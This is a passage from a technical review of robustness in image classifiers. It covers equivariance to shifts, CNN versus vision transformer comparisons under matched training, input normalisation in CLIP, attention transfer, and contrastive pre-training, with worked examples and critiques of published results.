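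For example, suppose a classifier has two outputs, and moving an image by 0.01 pixels raises one score by 0.003 and lowers the other by 0.001. The rates are 0.3 and −0.1 per pixel, and the error for this image is the average of their squares, 0.05. Displacements of a fraction of a pixel matter because tests that use whole pixels can miss aliasing. The derivative follows the chain rule, so Gruver and colleagues could divide a network's error among its layers. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and from thresholds and other nonlinear operations. In transformers, the largest part came from the first step, which cuts the image into patches and is a convolution with a large stride.

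Gruver and colleagues found that, across 410 classifiers, more accurate models had lower equivariance error. At equal accuracy, they found no significant difference in this error between convolutional networks and transformers, and many trained transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks. Larger models, more data and better training methods reduced the error more than Zhang's filter did. One of these methods relied on Mixup and CutMix, which have no obvious connection with displacement.

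The models' learned equivariance was weaker on test images than on training images, and weaker still on medical images. The gap was about the same for convolutional networks and transformers. This is consistent with the adaptive sampling results, because aliasing prevents ordinary convolutional networks from having the exact invariance that adaptive sampling provides.

### Built-in symmetry in larger models

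Building in a symmetry may seem unnecessary if training can teach it, and it can also require more computation. *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025) recounts earlier work in which rotation-invariant ResNets usually beat ordinary ones with the same number of parameters on ImageNet but took far longer to train, because each parameter is used in more calculations. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) describes a growing view that developers should give up built-in equivariance and scale up simpler models, since augmentation can close the gap given enough computation.

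In the paper's own experiments, on networks that predict the forces between atoms, the advantage of equivariant designs instead grew with scale. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports a more mixed result for transformers that model the interactions of rigid bodies. Augmentation let ordinary models catch up with equivariant ones on limited data if they trained for long enough, but equivariant models did better at every computing budget tested.

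These are physical problems with exact symmetries, since rotating a molecule does not change its energy, whereas a photograph usually has a right way up. Even so, *Quick ViTs* (2025) reports that transformers with built-in equivariance to rotations and reflections kept their ImageNet accuracy with considerably less computation. This answers the objection about computation, at least for that design.

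*REViT* (2026) reports a larger gain in accuracy. Its equivariant transformer, with 18 million parameters, reached 79.27% on ImageNet, compared with 72.08% for an ordinary transformer with 22 million parameters that was trained on rotated and mirrored images. But the equivariant transformer also uses convolution, and an equivariant ResNet with 11 million parameters reached 77.37%, so much of the gap may come from convolution rather than the added symmetry. Both image results measure accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so they don't show whether built-in symmetry helps under distribution shift or in models trained on hundreds of millions of images.

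### How stable current models are

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures the stability of representations in four CLIP models and two DINOv2 models, which Meta trained on images without captions. The study applied nine kinds of change to images, including JPEG compression, blur and noise, at several strengths. Every representation has length 1, and stability is measured by the radius of the smallest ball containing the representations of all versions of an image, so a radius of 0 means the changes have no effect.

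CLIP's transformers were more stable than its ResNets of similar size under every change. Among models with the same transformer design, neither CLIP nor DINOv2 was always more stable. Under JPEG compression, the average radius was 0.038 for DINOv2 and 0.084 for CLIP, but under defocus blur it was 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP. Larger CLIP models were generally less stable than smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 model was more stable than the smaller one.

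These movements make classification less accurate. On ImageNet, blur that imitates frosted glass lowered the zero-shot accuracy of a large CLIP model from 68.4% to 59.0%, and the accuracy of a linear probe on the larger DINOv2 model from 86.6% to 82.9%. These results don't show which kind of pre-training is more robust, because the models differ in size and only the linear probe learned from ImageNet's labels.

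Models that answer questions about images can also be fragile. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine open models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on 869 multiple-choice questions from the MMBench benchmark. The table shows how often an alteration turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

| Alteration | Average over nine models (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling, strong | 33.2 | 29.2–35.8 |
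| Elastic distortion, strong | 28.0 | 26.4–32.0 |
| Glass blur, weak | 10.7 | 7.9–14.2 |
| Darkening, strong | 4.2 | 2.5–6.6 |
| JPEG compression, strong | 1.8 | 0.8–4.3 |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that such models cope better with changes to colour and brightness (photometric changes) than with changes to spatial structure. The difference is not absolute. Strong noise lowered the accuracy of one model family, InternVL3.5, by 12.4 points, and at the weakest setting accuracy fell by no more than one point in about 80% of all combinations of model and alteration. Glass blur did less harm at higher settings, perhaps because the added smoothing hides the edges left by displaced pixels. Neither study tested plain displacements, so they don't show whether today's models still have the weakness that Azulay and Weiss found.

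### When the answer should change

Mirroring the MMBench images from left to right lowered accuracy by 6.9 points on average, and mirroring them from top to bottom lowered it by 10.3. Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct readings of the altered image, since a mirrored "b" looks like a "d" and an object that was on the left is now on the right. Saxena and colleagues scored every response against the original answer key, so their figures do not separate such cases from real failures.

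Exact invariance can be harmful. A network that ignores all rotations cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9 if one is an exact rotation of the other. Augmentation can be limited to small angles that preserve the label. Azulay and Weiss warn that enforcing invariance to position for every possible image may also lower accuracy on collections where photographers' habits make an object's position informative.

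## Convolutional networks and vision transformers under matched training

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position. If a filter has a weight $w_\delta$ for each offset δ within its window, its output at position p is

$$y_p = \sum_{\delta} w_\delta\, x_{p+\delta}$$

Convolutional networks are built on the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. They combine information from distant parts of an object only in later layers, after merging many small windows. They are therefore likely to make errors when a familiar local pattern, such as fur, influences the output more than the arrangement of the object's parts.

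A vision transformer assumes less. For each patch i, self-attention forms a weighted sum over all patches j:

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

The network computes the vectors q, k and v, each of length d, from the patches, so the weights $a_{ij}$ change with every image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches of 16 by 16, which gives 38,416 pairs. Even the first layer can connect a tortoise's head with its feet, but it can just as easily connect the tortoise with the sea behind it. A transformer also has to learn which patches tend to belong together, so developers usually train it on more images or with stronger augmentation, which makes it hard to separate the effects of architecture and training.

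### What early comparisons left unmatched

In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) write that several studies found transformers lost less accuracy than ResNets under corruption, but that most such comparisons varied the training recipe or treated each architecture as a whole. The models often differed in size too. ViT-B, a standard transformer, has 86 million parameters, while ResNet-50 has about 25 million.

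In the ImageNet-A results of Hendrycks and colleagues, the comparison between convolutional networks and transformers depends heavily on which models are chosen. The transformers they tested were two sizes of DeiT, which is trained on ImageNet alone but with heavy augmentation, including Mixup. Res2Net is a ResNet whose blocks process features at several scales.

| Network | Type | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) |
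|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 2.2 |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 6.1 |
| ResNet-50 with Mixup | Convolutional | 6.6 |
| Res2Net-50 | Convolutional | 14.6 |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 19.0 |
| Res2Net-152 | Convolutional | 22.4 |
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 28.2 |

DeiT-S leads ResNet-50 by nearly 17 points but leads Res2Net-50, which has a similar number of parameters, by only 4.4. Mixup alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 4.4 points, so Hendrycks and colleagues warn that Mixup might explain the transformer's remaining lead. ResNet-50 also represents convolutional networks unfairly here, because the test consists of photographs that ResNet-50s got wrong.

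### Matching size, data and recipe

Bai, Mei and colleagues tried to remove these differences in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021). They compared ResNet-50 with the 22-million-parameter DeiT-S, training both only on ImageNet and with more similar recipes. Both networks reached about 77% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

The transformer's advantage against adversarial attacks disappeared once Bai and colleagues changed the ResNet-50's activation function or training augmentations, depending on the attack. After adversarial training, the ordinary ResNet-50 classified about 26% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, and DeiT-S about 35.5%. Replacing the ResNet's ReLU activation function with GELU, which transformers use, made it match DeiT-S almost exactly. ReLU sets negative values to zero and so has a sharp corner, while GELU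 is smooth. Against attacks that paste a small adversarial patch into the image, ResNet-50 did as well as DeiT-S once its training included augmentations from the transformer's recipe, such as CutMix.

The transformer still performed better under distribution shift. DeiT-S scored about 12% on ImageNet-A and ResNet-50 about 3%, and the transformer also made fewer errors on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet. Giving the ResNet more of the transformer's training recipe did not close the gap. Distillation, in which one network is trained to imitate another's outputs, did not close it either, since a transformer distilled from a ResNet outperformed a ResNet distilled from a transformer. Bai and colleagues concluded that the advantage came largely from the self-attention architecture and did not require pre-training on a large external dataset.

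ImageNet-A, the only one of these three tests with a natural shift, was built using ResNet-50. The two synthetic tests do not have this problem. But the comparison included only one network of each kind, and ResNet-50 and DeiT-S differ in much more than their use of attention.

Pinto, Torr and Dokania tested newer convolutional networks in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022). Their main convolutional model was ConvNeXt, which uses no attention but adopts many of the transformer's other design choices and a modern training recipe. It was as robust as the best transformers, and more robust on some tests, but neither family was consistently more robust. Both families relied on texture, backgrounds and whichever cue was simplest to learn. Pinto and colleagues compared strong models of each family rather than changing one component at a time, so their results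 contradict the claim that transformers are generally more robust but don't identify what makes a particular network robust.

Wang, Bai and colleagues took up that problem in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022), by adding parts of the transformer's design to convolutional networks. Three changes helped:

- The first layer cuts the image into patches that do not overlap, as a transformer does, instead of sliding a small filter across it.
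- Later layers use larger filters, so that each value depends on a wider area.
- Each block contains fewer activation and normalisation layers.

With all three, purely convolutional networks were at least as robust as a transformer of similar size on tests that included corruptions, renditions and sketches. Architecture did matter in the matched comparison with ResNet-50, but these results show that self-attention was not necessary for the advantage.

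The same change can help with one kind of shift and hurt with another. Gruver and colleagues found that cutting the image into patches is also the main source of a transformer's equivariance error.

### Patch size, resolution and pooling under noise

Kim and colleagues studied how individual design choices affect robustness, using 1,174 pre-trained models from timm, a public library. They ranked the models by ImageNet accuracy, then added strong Gaussian noise to the test images and ranked them again. They counted a model as robust if it rose in the ranking. Larger patches, lower input resolution and average pooling were associated with greater robustness.

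The proposed mechanism is averaging. If each pixel carries independent noise with variance σ², the average of k × k pixels has noise variance σ²/k², so going from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches cuts the variance to a quarter. Kim and colleagues prove a limit of this form for filters that smooth the image. A trained filter that responds to fine detail may not meet this condition.

Pooling works in a similar way. For a window of four equal values, average pooling cuts the mean squared error from noise to 0.25σ². Max pooling keeps whichever value the noise has raised most, which adds a bias of about 1.03σ and gives a mean squared error of 1.55σ². In ResNet-50s trained from scratch, replacing max pooling with average pooling in the first stage raised accuracy on noisy pictures of aircraft from 27.3% to 43.1%, but accuracy on noisy pictures of birds rose only from 26.1% to 26.8%.

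Changes in rank can be misleading because a model that starts higher has less room to rise. A ViT-B with 32-pixel patches rose 506 places, from 1,075th to 569th, while its counterpart with 16-pixel patches started higher and rose 375. The model with 16-pixel patches was still more accurate on noisy images, at 62.2% against 58.4%, and the two had lost almost the same number of points. The evidence on resolution is stronger. Noise reduced a small transformer's accuracy from 78.8% to 59.2% at 224 pixels and from 81.1% to 56.6% at 384 pixels, so the higher-resolution version was more accurate on clean images but less accurate on noisy ones.

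### Input normalisation in CLIP's transformers

CLIP's transformers fell in the noise ranking while most comparable transformers trained on labelled images rose. Li and colleagues had seen CLIP do badly on noisy digits and suspected that such noise was rare in its training data. Kim and colleagues instead attribute the problem to input normalisation, a step before the network.

Normalisation subtracts a fixed mean μ from each colour channel and divides the result by a fixed standard deviation s. The supervised transformers in the comparison use s = 0.5 (the Inception constants), while CLIP uses values between 0.26 and 0.28. A disturbance of 0.1 in a pixel therefore becomes 0.2 in the supervised models but up to 0.38 in CLIP. If L is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its normalised input, then a disturbance η changes the output by at most

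$$\frac{L}{s_{\min}}\,\|\eta\|$$

With the same L, this limit is 0.5/0.2613 ≈ 1.91 times as high for CLIP.

To test the explanation, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models with each set of constants on five datasets and added noise only at test time. The table shows results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and for a transformer of the same size that was trained on about 14 million labelled images and used the Inception constants.

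| Noisy test images | CLIP, own constants (%) | CLIP, Inception constants (%) | Supervised transformer (%) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 70.2 | 77.3 | 92.6 | 32% |
| Caltech-101 objects | 76.9 | 86.9 | 95.4 | 54% |
| Aircraft | 49.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 77% |
| Birds | 57.7 | 65.1 | 83.7 | 28% |
| Cars | 72.4 | 80.2 | 83.3 | 72% |

The constants matter, and changing them takes almost no effort. Accuracy on noisy pet pictures rose by 21.6 points for a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion captioned images. But most of the gap for OpenAI's model remained on pets and birds. Accuracy on clean aircraft pictures also rose, from 61.9% to 73.4%, so part of the benefit was not specific to noise. The new constants apparently made fine-tuning itself work better.

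The theoretical limit is inconclusive, because normalisation magnifies the image as much as the noise. A network trained with small constants can compensate with smaller weights in its first layer. This would explain why the supervised transformer lost only 0.7 points on noisy pet images when fine-tuned with CLIP's constants.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether CLIP's weights were the cause by replacing parts of the network with the corresponding parts of a supervised one. Accuracy on noisy pets rose from 58.4% to at most 63.8%. They took this as evidence that the weights were not the main cause, but the parts of a trained network depend on one another, so a transplanted part may fail even if it was robust in its original network. A transformer pre-trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, without labels or captions, reached only 38.9% on noisy birds with the Inception constants,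 so pre-training seems to matter as well. All these tests used Gaussian noise, so they don't show whether the constants affect other corruptions.

### Copying a teacher's attention

If self-attention were the source of a transformer's robustness, a network that copied a good teacher's attention should also be robust. Li, Tian and colleagues tested this in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024). Their student networks regained most of the accuracy of fine-tuned networks but were less robust. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, repeated the experiment at a smaller scale and measured how closely the students' attention matched the teacher's.

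The teacher was a small transformer (ViT-S) that had learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images from 100 ImageNet classes. Ponnock trained three kinds of student with the same design. The first started from random weights and learned only from labels. The second started from all the teacher's weights and was then fine-tuned. The third, the attention student, started from random weights and learned both to classify images and to reproduce the teacher's attention weights $a_{ij}$ in every layer.

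The attention student matched the teacher almost perfectly on new images, with a KL divergence of 0.017. The fine-tuned student's divergence was 1.65, even though it had started as an exact copy of the teacher.

Ponnock measured robustness on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNetV2 by dividing accuracy on each shifted test set by ordinary accuracy on the same classes, then averaging the four ratios. Ponnock calls the result effective robustness, but Taori and colleagues defined that term as the distance from a baseline curve. The table gives the fine-tuned student's lead in hundredths of the ratio, and Ponnock had fixed 1.0 in advance as the smallest gap that would count. Each row has a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the images.

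| Epoch at which training first stopped | Gap at that point | Gap after all 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 5.75 | 0.44 |
| 220 | 3.23 | 0.13 |
| 290 | 1.81 | 1.10 |

A standard rule had stopped the runs early, when ordinary accuracy appeared to level off. When Ponnock let them finish, the gap fell below the threshold for two seeds and ended just above it for the third. The copied attention hardly changed during the extra training, so something else in the network must have improved. Ponnock suggests that it was the features (the information each patch passes on when others attend to it), but did not measure them directly.

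The ratio overstates how much of this was a gain in robustness. In the earlier example, standard models A and B both lay on the baseline, so neither had any effective robustness in the original sense, yet the ratio was 57/70 (0.81) for A and 69/80 (0.86) for the larger model B. The ordinary accuracy of the student that had stopped at epoch 145 also rose from 82.5% to 88.5% over the remaining epochs, which would raise its ratio even without a gain in robustness. Ponnock acknowledges that the trend with training time reverses under the baseline definition. Comparing students at equal ordinary accuracy avoids most of the problem, and at the highest accuracy that both kinds reached, the gaps were 0.37, −0.30 and 0.49.

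Ponnock also changed the attention deliberately, by penalizing patches for attending to the same places. The strongest penalty moved this overlap further from that of the fine-tuned students, by half the gap between them and the attention students. Robustness at matched accuracy did not detectably change, with average changes between −0.57 and +0.82 hundredths across the four penalty strengths and two matching methods. With three seeds per strength, the uncertainty was at least ±2.6 hundredths, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

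The gap did not close on ImageNet-C. The completed attention students had ratios of about 0.71, below both the fine-tuned student (0.75) and the one trained from scratch (0.72), although Ponnock tested only one seed of each of those two. Copying attention therefore did not guarantee robustness to corruptions, even after full training.

### Can architecture outweigh data?

Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMP*, make a much stronger claim for architecture. They replaced both transformers in CLIP, one for images and one for text, with Mamba networks. Mamba reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary h of what it has read:

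$$h_t = \bar{A}\,h_{t-1} + \bar{B}\,x_t$$

CLIMP has two versions, one with Mamba-1 as the text network and one with Mamba-2. In Mamba-2, $\bar{A}$ multiplies the old summary by a single number λ. If λ is 0.9, a word ten steps back has about 0.35 of its original weight, so nearby words matter more. Both versions use the same image network, VMamba, which scans the patches along four paths so that each patch receives information from every direction.

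Shabtay and colleagues trained their CLIMP models and several transformer versions on the same 12 million captioned images. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the Mamba-2 version of CLIMP, a plain transformer, and RoPE-ViT, the best transformer, which encodes patch positions differently from the plain one.

| Model | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
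| ViT-B/16 | 30.0 | 42.9 | 13.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
| RoPE-ViT-B/16 | 34.4 | 47.8 | 16.3 | 27.4 | 40.1 |
| CLIMP with Mamba-2 | 37.0 | 46.6 | 15.6 | 27.0 | 49.8 |

On ImageNet-O, this version and a Mamba-1 version (48.1%) also beat a CLIP transformer (42.3%) trained on 167 times as many images, from LAION-2B. Shabtay and colleagues call this direct evidence that an architecture's inductive biases can outweigh dataset size.

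ImageNet-O tests whether a model is less confident about unfamiliar pictures than about ordinary ImageNet pictures, which is not what this argument needs. Hendrycks and colleagues built it from 2,000 pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes (*Triceratops* is a class, for example, but *Tyrannosaurus* is not). They chose pictures to which a ResNet-50 confidently gave one of those classes anyway. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well confidence separates these pictures from ordinary ImageNet ones. Random guessing scores about 17%.

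Measuring accuracy requires correct labels, but these pictures were chosen because they belong to none of ImageNet's classes. If the labels are the classes ResNet-50 wrongly chose, a higher score means more agreement with ResNet-50's mistakes. If they are the objects' true names, the test measures recognition of additional categories. Neither score would show that a model can detect unfamiliar pictures or recognise familiar objects under a distribution shift.

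The comparison with the larger CLIP model has other weaknesses. Shabtay and colleagues started all their image networks from ImageNet weights, so the networks had learned from more than a million labelled photographs before training on captions. Hendrycks and colleagues also advised using ImageNet-O only for models trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because the task becomes trivial for a model that has seen the outside categories in training. The two billion web images used to train the larger CLIP model almost certainly include those categories.

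Among the models trained on the same captions, the evidence for Mamba is modest. The Mamba-2 version averages 31.6% on the four tests other than ImageNet-O, and RoPE-ViT averages 31.5%. On ImageNet-O, the two transformers in the table are 12.4 points apart, more than the 9.7 points between RoPE-ViT and CLIMP. The text networks also differed, since the transformers used Meta's LLaMA language model. When Shabtay and colleagues paired VMamba with LLaMA too, its average zero-shot accuracy on 28 datasets was 26.1%, below RoPE-ViT's 27.3%. With Mamba-1 as the text network for both, VMamba scored 29.6% and RoPE-ViT 28.1%. CLIMP's advantage thus depends on the combination of networks, and the ImageNet-O result doesn't show that architecture matters more than data.

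### Equal averages and different failures

Two classifiers with 80% accuracy may fail on exactly the same images or on largely different ones, and average accuracy doesn't show which. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 4% of images, and the second correctly classifies many of the images the first gets wrong.

Convolutional networks and vision transformers share many failures. DeiT-B classified only 28% of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly, although they were selected using a ResNet-50, not a transformer. The biases that Pinto and colleagues found in both families also suggest that the two have weaknesses in common.

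Differences do appear on individual test sets. Ponnock's fully trained attention students were close to the fine-tuned ones on average, but with every seed the fine-tuned students led on ImageNet-A, by 2.5 to 3.8 points, and the attention students led on ImageNet-R. All the students had the same architecture, so the training method alone produced this contrast. Shabtay and colleagues found a similar split between designs, with CLIMP ahead on ImageNetV2 and RoPE-ViT slightly ahead on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

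A small experiment by Shabtay and colleagues shows the clearest effect of a built-in assumption. They trained three-layer versions of VMamba and a transformer on CIFAR-10. With normal images, VMamba reached 69.3% accuracy and the transformer 67.5%. With the patches of each image shuffled, VMamba fell to 46.4% and the transformer to 59.7%. VMamba's assumption about which patches belong together gave it a slight advantage on normal images, but left it 13 points behind the transformer when shuffling made the assumption false. We can infer little from this about ordinary shifts, where objects keep their parts in place and both designs can use that regularity.

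## Contrastive learning from images alone

A network's architecture builds in some assumptions, while contrastive pre-training teaches the network which changes to an image to ignore. The simplest form of this pre-training needs only photographs and a set of augmentations, without labels or captions.

### How SimCLR works

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, the starting point for much later work. Each training step goes as follows:

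1. The program takes a batch of N photographs and makes two altered copies of each, called views, by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Two views of the same photograph form a positive pair, and views of different photographs form negative pairs.
2. An encoder, here a ResNet-50, turns each view into a representation h of 2,048 numbers.
3. A small additional network, the projection head, turns h into a vector z of 128 numbers.
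4. A loss function compares the vectors z, and the optimiser adjusts both networks to lower the loss.

After training, developers throw away the projection head and use h.

The loss is a form of InfoNCE. Write sim for the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For a view i whose partner is j, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

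where the sum runs over the other 2N − 1 views. The fraction can be read as the probability of picking the right partner from all the other views. The temperature τ controls how strongly the most similar views dominate the sum.

An invented batch contains two photographs, one of a teapot and one of a dog, and τ = 0.5. The first views of the teapot and the dog have a similarity of 0.4, perhaps because both have a brown background.

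| View | Similarity to partner | Similarity to the other photograph's views | Fraction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot, first | 0.8 | 0.4 and 0 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Teapot, second | 0.8 | 0 and 0 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Dog, first | 0.6 | 0.4 and 0 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Dog, second | 0.6 | 0 and 0 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

For the first teapot view, the fraction is e^1.6/(e^1.6 + e^0.8 + e^0) = 4.95/8.18. The batch loss is the average of the last column, 0.50. A network that gave every view the same vector would match all positive pairs perfectly, but each fraction would be 1/3 and the loss would rise to 1.10. The negative pairs prevent this failure, which is called collapse.

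A linear probe on SimCLR's ResNet-50 reached 69.3% accuracy on ImageNet. A probe on a network four times as wide reached 76.5%, the same as an ordinary ResNet-50 trained with labels.

### What the augmentations remove

If random crops are the only augmentation, a network can match views by colour alone, because most patches of a photograph have similar colours. Chen and colleagues therefore combined crops with colour distortion. Increasing the distortion from an eighth of its usual strength to full strength raised the linear probe's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered a supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%.

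Much of the invariance arises in the projection head, which developers discard after pre-training. When Chen and colleagues added rotation to the augmentations, a classifier could identify the rotation from the encoder's output, h, with 67.6% accuracy, but from the projection head's output, z, with only 25.6%, about chance level. For detecting added noise, the accuracies were 99.5% and 59.6%, where chance is 50%. Pre-training on noisy views therefore doesn't ensure that a classifier built on h will ignore noise.

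Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) ran a more controlled experiment in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They rendered images of seven kinds of object with known positions, colours and lighting, trained encoders with InfoNCE, and tried to predict each property from the representation. The last three columns give R², where 1 means perfect prediction.

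| Augmentation | Object class (% correct) | Background colour | Object position | Spotlight position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 42 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Small crops | 14 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 100 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.93 |

With small crops alone, the encoder learned the background colour, but the object's class could be predicted from its representation with only 14% accuracy, which is chance level for seven classes. Adding colour distortion made background colour useless as a shortcut. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that combining the two augmentations isolates class as the only content, but in their results the representation also retained the spotlight's position, which they had set independently of the class.

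### When training separates content from style

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also proved when this kind of training should work. They assume that a smooth, invertible process f generates each image x from hidden factors, x = f(c, s). Augmentation may change the style s but never the content c. Let x̃ be the augmented image, g the encoder, and H the entropy of its outputs, a measure of how widely they spread. Any smooth encoder that minimises

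$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\|^2 - H(g(x))$$

then captures all of the content and none of the style, except that it may encode the content in a different form. The first term penalises any response to style. The second rewards varied outputs, and the encoder can vary its outputs without penalty only by using the content. With a very large number of negative pairs, InfoNCE approximates this objective.

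The proof requires that every style factor has some chance of changing, that the encoder has as many outputs as there are content factors, and that training has unlimited data and finds the best possible solution. Real augmentations tend to change several factors together, which may violate the proof's assumptions.

Even if the assumptions hold, "content" means only whatever the augmentations leave unchanged. The sea behind a turtle counts as content if it survives cropping and recolouring, so the theorem does not rule out reliance on spurious features. Training may also miss the best solution. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) shows that contrastive learning has many local minima that discard significant information, and describes networks that learned the background object in an image and ignored the digit.

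### Transfer without similar features

Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) argue in *Connect, Not Collapse* that contrastive pre-training can make a classifier work in a new domain without removing style or other differences between domains, provided that the model represents domain and class separately.

Their example has sketches and photographs of clocks and butterflies, with labels only for the sketches. Augmentation sometimes makes images from different groups look alike. A photograph without colour looks more like a sketch, and a tight crop of a butterfly may resemble part of a clock. Four parameters describe how strongly augmentation connects two images: ρ if they share both class and domain, α if they share only the class, β if they share only the domain, and γ if they share neither.

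Shen and colleagues calculated the best representation exactly for a simplified contrastive loss. There are four possible features, and a three-dimensional representation keeps the three strongest. One of those it keeps has the same value for every image, so it is useless for classification. The table shows the other three of the four features, with invented strengths for ρ = 10 and β = 4.

| Feature | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Strength | If α = 3, γ = 1 | If α = 1, γ = 3 |
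|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | + | + | − | − | ρ + β − α − γ | 10 | 10 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | ρ + α − β − γ | 8 | 4 |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | ρ + γ − α − β | 4 | 8 |

If α = 3 and γ = 1, the representation keeps the domain and class features and drops the mixed one. A classifier trained on sketches then relies on the class feature, which also works for photographs. If α = 1 and γ = 3, the mixed feature replaces the class feature, and the classifier mislabels every photograph. In general, transfer works if augmentation is most likely to change neither class nor domain, and more likely to change either one alone than both.

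Shen and colleagues tested this with SwAV, a related method that compares views through cluster assignments. On DomainNet, which includes photographs and sketches, a classifier using SwAV's features distinguished the domains with 8% error. The error was 14% for domain-adversarial training, which is designed to hide the domain. Yet the two methods had similar accuracy on the new domain, 44.9% for SwAV and 45.8% for adversarial training. Ordinary training with the same augmentations reached 37.7%.

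They also pre-trained on only the images whose domain was easiest to recognise, which connect the domains least. Accuracy on the test domain was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size. This supports their explanation, but all the pre-training included unlabelled images from the test domain, so the result doesn't show that SwAV works on domains absent from pre-training.

### The cost of discarding information

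Augmentation can remove information that a later task needs. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, added quarter-turn rotations to the augmentations in MoCo, a contrastive method similar to SimCLR, and trained it on 100 ImageNet classes. A linear probe's accuracy at predicting an image's rotation fell from 61.1% to 43.3%, and its accuracy at recognising objects fell from 81.0% to 79.4%.

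Their alternative, LooC, gives the encoder several projection heads. One learns to ignore every augmentation, and each of the others learns to stay sensitive to one augmentation and ignore the rest, so the shared encoder has to keep information about all of them. With rotation as an augmentation, LooC reached 65.2% accuracy on the rotation task and 80.2% on object classification. The next table gives accuracy in per cent on matching classes from the robustness tests. "Texture" means style transfer.

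| Training | ImageNet, 100 classes | ObjectNet, 13 classes | ImageNet-C, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 83.7 | 30.9 | 47.2 |
| MoCo | 81.0 | 29.2 | 48.2 |
| LooC with rotation | 80.2 | 34.2 | 42.7 |
| LooC with texture | 81.0 | 30.1 | 51.3 |
| LooC with both | 79.4 | 33.3 | 46.5 |

Rotation helped with ObjectNet's unusual poses but hurt on corrupted images, while texture changes helped mainly with corruptions. This fits what Mintun and colleagues found in supervised training, where augmentations helped most with image changes that resembled them. MoCo itself was hardly more robust than the network trained with labels.

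### Contrastive and supervised training compared

*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) compares the two kinds of training more broadly, by corrupting either the images used in pre-training or those of the later task. The corruptions make images much darker or brighter, shuffle their patches, or shuffle the pixels within each patch. The study measures robustness by the share of its original accuracy that a model loses.

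When the researchers corrupted only the data for the later task, contrastive models usually lost less accuracy than supervised ones. On average across five datasets, two supervised ResNet-50s lost 39.8% and 40.7% of their accuracy, while nine contrastive ones lost between 32.8% and 36.5%. The gap could be small among vision transformers. On STL-10, a set of everyday objects, the better of the supervised models lost 23.3% and MoCo's transformer version lost 22.3%.

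Corrupting the pre-training images reversed the result. On CIFAR-10, supervised training lost an average of 16.7%, while the contrastive methods lost 20.3 to 25.2%. On 100 ImageNet classes, MoCo lost an average of 28.0% over eight corruptions. The paper gives an average of 6.65% for supervised training, but its eight individual results average 11.0%, which is still far below MoCo's loss.

Much of the weakness to shuffling comes from a conflict between the corruption and the augmentations. If an image is shuffled before it is cropped, two crops no longer have a consistent layout. When the researchers cropped first and shuffled afterwards, MoCo's accuracy with one kind of shuffling rose from 65.4% to 77.6%, compared with 82.6% without corruption.

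MoCo was more robust than supervised training to changes in whole datasets. When generated images replaced CIFAR-10's training images, MoCo lost 0.9% of its accuracy on average, compared with 7.7% for supervised training.

The researchers suggest that supervised training squeezes each class into too small a region of the representation space and loses variation that helps with corrupted images. When they added a term to the supervised loss to spread representations out, accuracy on images with shuffled patches rose from 39.7% to 44.3%, with no loss on clean images. The experiment was small and used CIFAR-10, but it suggests that supervised training can gain some of the same benefit.

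### DINOv2 and DINOv3

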